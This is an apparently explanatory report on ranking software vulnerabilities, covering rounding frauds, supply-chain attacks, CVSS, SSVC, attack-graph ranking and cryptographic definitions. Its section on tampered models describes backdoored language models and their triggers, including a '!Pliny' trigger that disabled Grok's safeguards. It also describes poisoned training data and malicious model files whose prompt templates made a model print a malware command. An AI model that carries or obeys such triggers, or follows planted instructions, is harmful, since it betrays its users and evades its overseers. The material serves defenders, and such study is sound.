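Fraudsters often don't need to falsify any readings, because a program's own rules can produce the wrong result. Suppose Harbour Hotels sells loyalty points for 1.9 cents each and rounds every bill down to a whole cent. A guest can buy 100 points one at a time for $1.00, instead of $1.90 for all of them together, and then exchange them for $1.90 of credit. A guest who does this for a million points pays $10,000 and gets $19,000 of credit, using only purchases that any guest is allowed to make.

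The value of this flaw also depends on facts outside the program. If the guest's bank charged 1 cent per payment, each point would cost 2 cents and the scheme would lose money. If the bank later dropped the charge, the flaw would become profitable without any change to the hotel's software.

A rounding error caused a much larger loss at Balancer, a group of smart contracts that let people trade digital currencies from shared pools. Trail of Bits' *Balancer hack analysis and guidance for the DeFi ecosystem* (2025) reports that attackers took more than $100 million on 3 November 2025. Barda, Zaikin and Vanunu (2025), in *How an Attacker Drained $128M from Balancer Through Rounding Error Exploitation*, put the loss at $128.64 million in under 30 minutes. The attacker arranged batches of trades so that small losses of precision underpriced a pool's own token, then traded at the false price and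 repeated the process. Auditors had noticed a rounding problem in Balancer's code in 2021 but did not determine how severe it was.

The attacker gained no account, password or privilege on Balancer's systems that other traders lacked, so a ranking limited to the four capabilities in premise 2 would have put this flaw last. CVSS does include integrity, but a fraud like the false refund at Harbour Hotels scores 4.3 in version 3.1 if the analyst rates the loss of integrity as Low and 6.5 if High. To choose a rating, the analyst has to judge how much false refunds would matter to the hotel.

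Some frauds involve no software flaw, so a ranking of flaws can't include them. An accounts clerk at the water company could replace a contractor's bank details with their own and approve the next invoice. The clerk's job requires permission to do both. The company could require a second person to approve such changes, but no repair to the accounting program would let it distinguish a false bank account from a real one.

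### Tampering with a software supplier

An attacker who alters a supplier's software also creates something that looks right but is wrong. But here customers run the altered software, which gives the attacker code execution on their machines.

The Miasma worm spread in this way in June 2026. NSFOCUS's *AI Security Incident Case* describes how attackers hijacked the credentials that an automated build system used to publish software packages under Red Hat's name. They added malicious code to 32 packages, and the code ran when a developer installed one of them. The packages carried signatures meant to prove the integrity of the supply chain. Such a signature can confirm that a package came from the supplier's build system, as these had, but not that its code is harmless.

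Miasma later reached dozens of Microsoft's code repositories, where developers' AI coding tools executed its code without anyone having to install a package. Expert Insights' *Worm Hijacked Dozens of Microsoft’s GitHub Repos to Steal Credentials* quotes Microsoft as saying that it restored the repositories after review and notified a small number of customers who might have downloaded the content.

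The ordinary ranking by capability works well here. The attackers began with key material, used it to run code on other people's machines, and searched those machines for more key material. A defender who ranked publishing credentials and code execution highly would have protected the right things without knowing what the attackers planned next. The rank of a publishing credential should still depend on how many people install the package and how sensitive their machines are.

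### Tampered models and training data

An AI model's weights are the numbers that determine its output. They are data, so an attacker can change them to alter the model's behaviour without running code on its users' machines. Banerjee, a researcher on AI policy, distinguishes sabotage, which makes a model less capable, from subversion, which gives it specific harmful behaviours.

ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, dismissed an intern who it said had "maliciously interfered" with the training of its models, Fortune (2024) reported. It then sued the intern for 8 million yuan ($1.1 million), according to Insurance Journal (2024).

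An attacker can subvert a model with a backdoor, which makes it misbehave only when its input contains a certain trigger. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) notes that such models behave normally under almost all conditions. If one prompt in a million contains the trigger, 100,000 randomly chosen test prompts have only about a 10% chance of including it. Banerjee points out that the attacker faces a trade-off, because a rarer trigger is harder to find but affects fewer users.

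Microsoft researchers have demonstrated a backdoor that requires changing only a few of a model's neurons, according to TechRadar's *'Model weights need the same level of scrutiny as code'*. Evidence of deliberate attacks on training data is weaker. Banerjee describes how Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's xAI, learned a backdoor by accident. Its training data included many social media posts by a researcher known as Pliny, who publishes ways around models' safeguards, and typing "!Pliny" switched off Grok's safeguards.

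AdNews' *Poison groups are 'lobotomising' AI systems* (2026) reports that people posting false information in a deliberate campaign to confuse AI systems once led DuckDuckGo's search summary to state that Donald Trump had died of rabies. Anyone with a Reddit account can write such posts. But a search summary can use newly retrieved posts, so the incident does not show that anyone altered a model's training.

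The clearest recent case of tampering with model files was an attempt at code execution. Düzgün (2026), in *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*, scanned all 3.27 million public model repositories on the sharing site Hugging Face and found five malicious models, with 2,428 downloads between them. In the main campaign, the attackers hid a program for controlling Windows computers at the end of the model file. Later they changed the template that formats each prompt so that the model would print a command for unpacking the hidden program. The download count doesn't show how many people ran that command.

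What an attacker gains from a poisoned model depends on what the model can do. Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues warn in *Trained to betray* (2026) that poisoned datasets and saved models can cause coding agents to execute an attacker's code. The same kind of backdoor in a model that only summarises hotel reviews could make it produce false summaries but not run commands.

To detect tampering, Banerjee recommends keeping signed records of how developers trained a model and regularly comparing its weights with a reference hash, a short fingerprint of the original file. This would reveal replaced weights, but not false training data that the developers had used unknowingly, since the fingerprint would then match the poisoned model.

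### Tests for wrong results

To recognise a wrong result, an oracle for integrity attacks needs a statement of what a right one looks like. The most direct kind is an invariant, a condition that must always hold, such as a rule that a refund never exceeds the price paid. A fuzzer could submit thousands of refund requests to Harbour Hotels' website and report any payments that broke the rule. After the Balancer theft, Trail of Bits called comprehensive documentation and testing of invariants essential. It added that the simple rule of always rounding in the system's favour was no longer enough to catch unusual cases.

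The control room's residual test also checks an invariant, that the flows around the triangle must nearly add up. The attacker passed the test by choosing false readings that satisfied this rule. Similarly, a dishonest clerk can make payments that leave the water company's books balanced. An invariant therefore works best against attackers who don't know it or can't satisfy it, unless it excludes every harmful result.

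Another method, differential testing, compares two implementations. The hotel could calculate each bill with two separately written programs and investigate whenever they disagreed. Nobody would need to know the correct bill in advance, although someone would have to work out which program was wrong. The method fails if both programs contain the same mistake or if an attacker can alter both. SentinelOne explained that the sabotage tool fast16 made such a comparison less useful by infecting several computers at one facility.

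Testers can also use metamorphic testing, which means running one program several times and checking a relation that must hold between the results. At Harbour Hotels, buying 100 points one at a time should never cost less than buying them together. It actually costs $1.00 one at a time and $1.90 together, so the test reveals the rounding flaw without anyone specifying the correct price of a point.

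| Test | What someone has to specify | Example of a wrong result it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Invariant | A condition that every result must meet | False meter readings that add up |
| Two implementations | Which results should be the same | The same mistake in both programs |
| Relation between runs | How the results should be related | Every price is twice what it should be |

None of these tests requires a description of the attacker. But the specifications can be hard to write, even for something as simple as a refund. If the hotel sometimes pays guests extra to compensate for a ruined holiday, the rule that a refund never exceeds the price will also reject legitimate payments.

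AI systems can do some of this work. *Finding bugs across the Python ecosystem with Claude and property-based testing*, by Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues, describes an agent that infers general properties a piece of code should have and then tests the code with many inputs. The agent found bugs in NumPy, SciPy and Pandas, three widely used Python packages for numerical work and data analysis, and the researchers validated its findings extensively by hand. Mathematics often determines what a numerical function should return, but the correct refund depends on the hotel's policy. An agent that saw only the refund form's code would find that the form accepts any amount, and might reasonably infer that the hotel intended this.

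## How much of an attacker model remains

The code of Harbour Hotels' refund form shows which amounts the form accepts, but somebody has to judge how much the hotel would mind paying them. A supporter of goal-agnostic ranking can say that this judgement concerns only the hotel. A sceptic can reply that people decide what to protect by thinking about who might attack it, so the ranking still contains an unwritten attacker model.

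### Assumptions behind security rules

People drew privilege boundaries to protect something, even though the boundaries look like technical facts. According to the Linux kernel documentation's *The Linux Kernel threat model*, ordinary users can by default keep their files, memory and messages from one another. A bug that breaks such a guarantee is a security breach.

Tarreau (2026), in *Documentation*, proposed this threat model after automated tools had led people to report many ordinary bugs as security bugs. Tarreau reserves the kernel's private security list for urgent bugs that give an attacker "a capability they are not supposed to have", are easy to exploit and threaten many users. That is close to ranking by capability, but what attackers are "not supposed to have" depends partly on a list of exclusions. The kernel developers don't count these as vulnerabilities:

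- bugs that require someone to mount a maliciously crafted disk image, because the administrator is responsible for what they mount
- bugs that require a fake USB device
- attacks that require physical access, unless the owner has configured the system to resist them
- attacks that cost vastly more than their "expected benefits", such as building a complete keyboard emulator to read seven leftover bytes of memory

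A company whose rivals mail rigged USB devices to its staff would choose different exclusions. The last exclusion assumes more about the attacker, because comparing an attack's cost with its benefit requires some idea of what the attacker wants.

Fuzzing has the same problem. OSS-Fuzz estimates the severity of the bugs it finds, but its *Bug fixing guidance* warns that the true severity depends on the project's threat model. For example, the guidance generally gives timeouts the lowest priority, but a timeout that lets an attacker redirect the program may be serious. In May 2024, a developer asked OSS-Fuzz to let project owners adjust its severity ratings. The CNCF, a foundation that supports open-source cloud software, advises projects to tell people who report flaws what threat model or minimum standard applies (CNCF, 2026).

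Suppose a hotel and a photography studio use the same picture-resizing program. A flaw in it is dangerous at the hotel, which accepts photos from strangers, but much less so at the studio, which resizes only its own. *Assessing security vulnerabilities* (2024), a guide to kernel bugs, deals with such differences by separating a general worst-case assessment from assessments for particular contexts. It treats every bug fix as a potential vulnerability, because whether anyone can exploit a bug depends so much on context.

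The sceptic is right that an attacker model remains, but most of these assumptions concern attackers' access and abilities, which goal-agnostic ranking was never meant to exclude. Attackers' aims enter through the kernel's comparison of costs with benefits, and through capability lists and rankings based on past attacks.

### What owners can say about their losses

Owners can often say what they would lose without guessing who would cause the loss. If the water company's pumps stop, its customers have no water, whether the cause was a criminal gang, a foreign government or a careless employee.

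CERT/CC's *What is SSVC?* describes a method that uses such statements. In Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC), people answer a few questions about a flaw, and a decision tree converts the answers into advice on how soon to act. The version that CISA (2022) published has four inputs:

- exploitation: whether anyone has used the flaw in an attack or published a way to exploit it
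- automatable: whether attackers could reliably automate the attack
- technical impact: whether the attacker gains partial or total control of the vulnerable software
- mission and well-being: how much essential work depends on the software, and how much a compromise would harm the public

The last input is high if the software directly provides an essential function or if its compromise would cause irreversible harm, such as several deaths. The advice ranges from "Track" (fixing the flaw on the normal schedule) to "Act" (fixing it as soon as possible).

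CISA's table gives the advice for all 36 combinations of answers. To measure an input's influence, one can change it from its lowest value to its highest while leaving the others alone:

| Input changed | Combinations of the other inputs | Combinations where the advice changes |
|---|---|---|
| Mission and well-being, low to high | 12 | 11 (92%) |
| Exploitation, none to active | 12 | 9 (75%) |
| Automatable, no to yes | 18 | 8 (44%) |
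| Technical impact, partial to total | 18 | 7 (39%) |

Technical impact, the input closest to a ranking by capability, changes the advice least often. (The count gives every combination equal weight, although some are probably much more common among real flaws.)

Suppose one flaw lets anyone stop the water company's treatment pumps, and another gives an attacker total control of the server that hosts the staff newsletter. Attackers could automate both attacks, but nobody has done so or published a method. CISA counts stopping a service as only partial control. The pump flaw still gets "Attend", which means repairing it sooner than usual, while the newsletter flaw gets "Track". The pump flaw ranks higher only because the company and the public would lose more from it.

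One sentence in CISA's guide treats the mission and well-being rating as a measure of how likely exploitation is, which the definitions don't support. It confuses the harm an attack would cause with an attacker's incentive to carry it out. For example, a dam failure would be a disaster for the people downstream even if no attacker had a reason to cause one.

Software makers usually don't know what each customer would lose in an attack, so CERT/CC includes an input for them called Utility, which estimates how much an attacker would benefit from a flaw relative to the effort. Utility depends on whether attackers can automate the attack and whether each vulnerable system is rich in resources. This reintroduces assumptions about what attackers want. A journalist's phone has few resources in this sense, but a government looking for the journalist's sources might value it more than a shop's whole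 database.

### Adjusting a severity score

CVSS can also account for the owner's losses. An organisation can rate its need for confidentiality, integrity and availability as High, Medium or Low, depending on whether a loss would be catastrophic, serious or limited (Rapid7, 2023). In version 3.1, these ratings multiply the matching loss by 1.5, 1 or 0.5 before it enters the formula.

Without such ratings, a remote flaw that exposes every file and one that freezes the server both score 7.5. A bus company that only publishes timetables might rate availability High and confidentiality Low:

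```
Freezing flaw: 6.42 × (1.5 × 0.56) + 3.89 = 9.28, which rounds up to 9.3
Exposing flaw: 6.42 × (0.5 × 0.56) + 3.89 = 5.69, which rounds up to 5.7
```

A law firm might choose the opposite ratings, which would reverse the order. Neither organization has to describe an attacker. In CVSS 4.0, these ratings can lower a score but never raise it, because FIRST assumes the worst case by default.

### Following an intruder through a network

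A network owner who rates each machine separately may overlook one that holds nothing important but gives access to another that holds something important. An attack graph shows how an intruder could move through a network by exploiting one flaw after another.

*Ranking Attack Graphs* (Mehta, Bartzis and colleagues, 2006) adapts PageRank, the algorithm Google used to rank web pages, to rank the states in an attack graph. In its model, an intruder picks each step at random from those available. In the paper's examples, the intruder continues with probability 0.85 after each step. Otherwise the intruder gives up or the defenders repair the system, and the attack starts again. A state's rank is the long-run share of time the intruder spends in it.

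In a simplified version, suppose an intruder on the internet can break into the water company's office computer or its web server, and the office computer leads to the accounts server. If the starting point has a weight of 1, the office computer and the web server each have a weight of 0.85/2 = 0.425, and the accounts server has a weight of 0.85 × 0.425 = 0.361. Dividing each weight by the total gives a rank of 0.45 for the starting point, 0.19 each for the office computer and the web server, and 0.16 for the accounts server.

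The office computer and the web server tie, although an intruder can move on to other positions from the office computer but not from the web server. This rank measures how often a random intruder reaches a position, not what the intruder can reach from there.

A separate rule, such as "no intruder gets root on this machine", represents the owner's losses. Mehta and colleagues add up the ranks of all the states that break the rule. In one example the total was 0.24, and stopping a remote-login service on the protected machine reduced it to 0.053. When they changed the rule to protect a different machine, the total was 0.31.

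The random intruder has no goal, but the model still assumes that attackers behave randomly. Mehta and colleagues argue that this assumption suits worms and intruders who repeatedly scan and probe, and they let a defender add a bias for an intruder's knowledge and intentions.

Sawilla and Ou pointed out in *Identifying Critical Attack Assets in Dependency Attack Graphs* (2008) that this measure can make a network look safer when it gains more attack paths. Suppose the water company connects two more vulnerable machines to the internet, neither of which leads to any other machine. The random intruder now picks the office computer half as often, so the accounts server's rank falls from 0.16 to 0.09, even though the route to it is as open as before.

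AssetRank works backwards from what the owner wants to protect. The owner gives weight to those assets, and the weight passes to whatever an intruder needs to reach them. If an intruder needs two flaws together, each receives the full weight, but if either would be enough, they share it.

Sawilla and Ou tested this on a network where machine F lies behind machine E, and only machines C and D can connect to E. Machine B can reach C and D but not E:

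| Machine with the flaw | Rank if all flaws are equally easy to exploit | Rank if C's flaw is hard to exploit |
|---|---|---|
| C | 0.0323 | 0.0127 |
| D | 0.0323 | 0.0453 |
| E | 0.0274 | 0.0303 |
| F | 0.0219 | 0.0229 |
| B | 0.0174 | 0.0188 |

When the flaws are equally easy to exploit, the stepping stones C and D rank above the machines behind them. The owner has to say what needs protection, but not why anyone would attack it.

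AssetRank still contains assumptions about how attackers choose their methods. Sawilla and Ou assume that attackers prefer direct routes, and suggest having experts set different preferences for amateurs and professional criminals. Another setting determines whether the ranking favours positions near the target or near the attacker, so the ranking depends on more than the network's connections.

### When owners and attackers value different things

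Suppose the water company has an old test computer that holds no data and would cost $300 to replace. It is also the only machine connected to both the office and the pump controllers. The computer is worth far more to a saboteur than to the company, but the company can still rank it correctly by following its connections to the pumps.

This doesn't work if the attacker wants to harm someone other than the defender. An intruder could use the test computer to send fraudulent emails to a bank's customers. The water company would lose very little, and the bank's customers are not on its list of assets. A defender can also count harm to outsiders, as CISA does with public well-being, but must first think of which outsiders could be harmed.

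Extortion is harder to deal with. Suppose Harbour Hotels logs every door that someone opens with a key card. The hotel uses the log only to check cleaners' hours and would pay perhaps $500 to replace it, so it rates the log's confidentiality as Low. A thief notices that the log shows who visited a government minister's room at night, and demands $200,000 not to publish it.

Strictly speaking, the hotel underestimated the asset value, which includes what it would lose if somebody stole the log. But it could hardly have estimated that loss without imagining what a thief might do with the log, because the harm from a disclosure depends on who receives the data and how they use it.

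The cost of a stoppage depends much less on the attacker. If a gang encrypts the booking database, the hotel loses bookings while the database is unavailable, whatever the gang wants. The gang's likely gain depends on how much the hotel would pay to recover the data, so in this case the data's value to the hotel is a reasonable guide to its value to the gang.

### Definitions that cover every attacker

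Cryptographers have a way to avoid guessing what an attacker wants to know. Shafi Goldwasser and Silvio Micali introduced semantic security in the early 1980s. An encryption scheme has this property if seeing a ciphertext (an encrypted message) gives an attacker with realistic computing power almost no help in working out anything about the message. The scheme may reveal the message's length. More formally, for every such attacker A who sees the ciphertext, there is an attacker B who doesn't see it but does almost as well:

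```
for every function f of the message m:
Pr[A(ciphertext, length of m) = f(m)]  ≤  Pr[B(length of m) = f(m)] + ε
```

Pr means probability, f(m) is whatever the attacker wants to know about the message m, and ε is negligibly small. Both attackers may start with the same background knowledge about m.

Suppose a newspaper asks whether one of its journalists has checked in at Harbour Hotels, and the hotel sends back an encrypted "yes" or "no", padded to the same length. Anyone can encrypt messages with the newspaper's public key. If the same message always produced the same ciphertext, an eavesdropper could encrypt "yes" and check whether the result matched. The scheme would fail to hide the function "is the answer yes?", so a public-key scheme has to add fresh randomness to each message.

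Noninterference, which Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer introduced in 1982, applies a similar idea to programs. For a program P without randomness, a secret input s and a public input p, the condition is:

```
public output of P(s1, p) = public output of P(s2, p)
for all secret inputs s1 and s2, and every public input p
```

If this holds, changing the secret never changes what an outsider sees. The output therefore gives them no information about the secret to exploit, whatever their goal.

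These definitions determine whether a system passes or fails, but they don't rank failures. An ordinary password check fails noninterference because its answer to a guess depends on the password. First American's document website also failed, but it exposed 850 million documents, while the password check reveals only whether one guess is right. To rank them, a defender needs a measure of how much each reveals or how much the loss would matter.

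Most useful programs also have to reveal some information, so developers must decide which exceptions to noninterference to allow. An integrity version of noninterference would require that untrusted inputs never affect trusted records. At Harbour Hotels, this would stop honest refund requests as well as false ones.

Definitions like these also keep some assumptions about attackers. Pendleton and colleagues note that the formal analysis of cryptography assumes attackers don't have the keys, so they treat leaks like Heartbleed as a problem of system security. They consider security measures highly successful for cryptographic building blocks but far less developed for whole systems.

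### Which tasks need which information

Defenders can use three kinds of information: technical facts about what a flaw allows and where it leads, the losses each outcome would cause the owner, and attackers' incentives, meaning what they would gain from the attack and what they would have to put into it.

| Task | Technical facts | Owner's losses | Attackers' incentives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrate that a flaw gives a capability | yes | no | no |
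| Rank two flaws when one dominates the other | yes | no | no |
| Find the stepping stones to a critical machine | yes | yes | no |
| Choose between repairing a data leak and a crash | yes | yes | sometimes |
| Predict which flaws attackers will use next month | yes | no | yes |
| Estimate the harm from extortion over stolen data | yes | yes | yes |

Even the tasks in the first two rows depend on somebody's decision about who may do what.

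CVSS base scores rely mainly on technical facts, while EPSS and CISA's version of SSVC also use information about attackers' behaviour. Koscinski and colleagues found that these three systems and a fourth agreed very little when rating the same Microsoft flaws. Some of this disagreement is to be expected because the systems use different information.

Comparing losses is enough to choose between two repairs only if the attacks are about equally likely or the losses differ greatly. Suppose an attack on the pump workstation would cost the water company $2 million, and one on the accounts server would cost $100,000. The company should repair the workstation first unless an attack on the accounts server is more than 20 times as likely. It needs to consider whether the ratio could be that large, but it doesn't need a precise forecast. Ratios nearly that large occur, for example between weak credentials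 and remote code execution in Google Cloud's figures for early 2025.

A system barred from modelling people, like the one in Hubinger's STEM AI proposal, could do the tasks that need only technical facts, such as finding a flaw, demonstrating a capability and tracing the connections from one machine to another. Under the kernel's rules for AI-assisted reports, quoted in *Linux Kernel Adds Documentation What Qualifies as Security Bug, Responsible AI*, reporters should similarly give verifiable facts and leave out speculation about the consequences. For example, a reporter could state that a bug lets any user gain CAP_NET_ADMIN, a permission that covers changes to the network's configuration.

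People could give such a system the owner's losses as plain numbers, perhaps 20 for the pump workstation and 1 for the accounts server. The system could then rank flaws without knowing what a pump is for. But the numbers would still carry some information about what people value, the difficulty Kumar and Garrabrant raised about abstract puzzles. Coarser ratings would reveal less. A rating of low, medium or high carries at most log2(3), or about 1.6 bits, per machine.

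Attackers' incentives are much harder to supply without defeating the purpose of the restriction. EPSS scores would give the system a summary of attackers' behaviour, and syzkaller's order of crash types reflects which bugs have done harm in the past. AssetRank has a similar input, the chance that an intruder gets into an account by deceiving its user, for which Sawilla and Ou suggest 80% for an ordinary user and 20% for an administrator. A system that can't reason about people could use those figures, but it couldn't check whether they were right.
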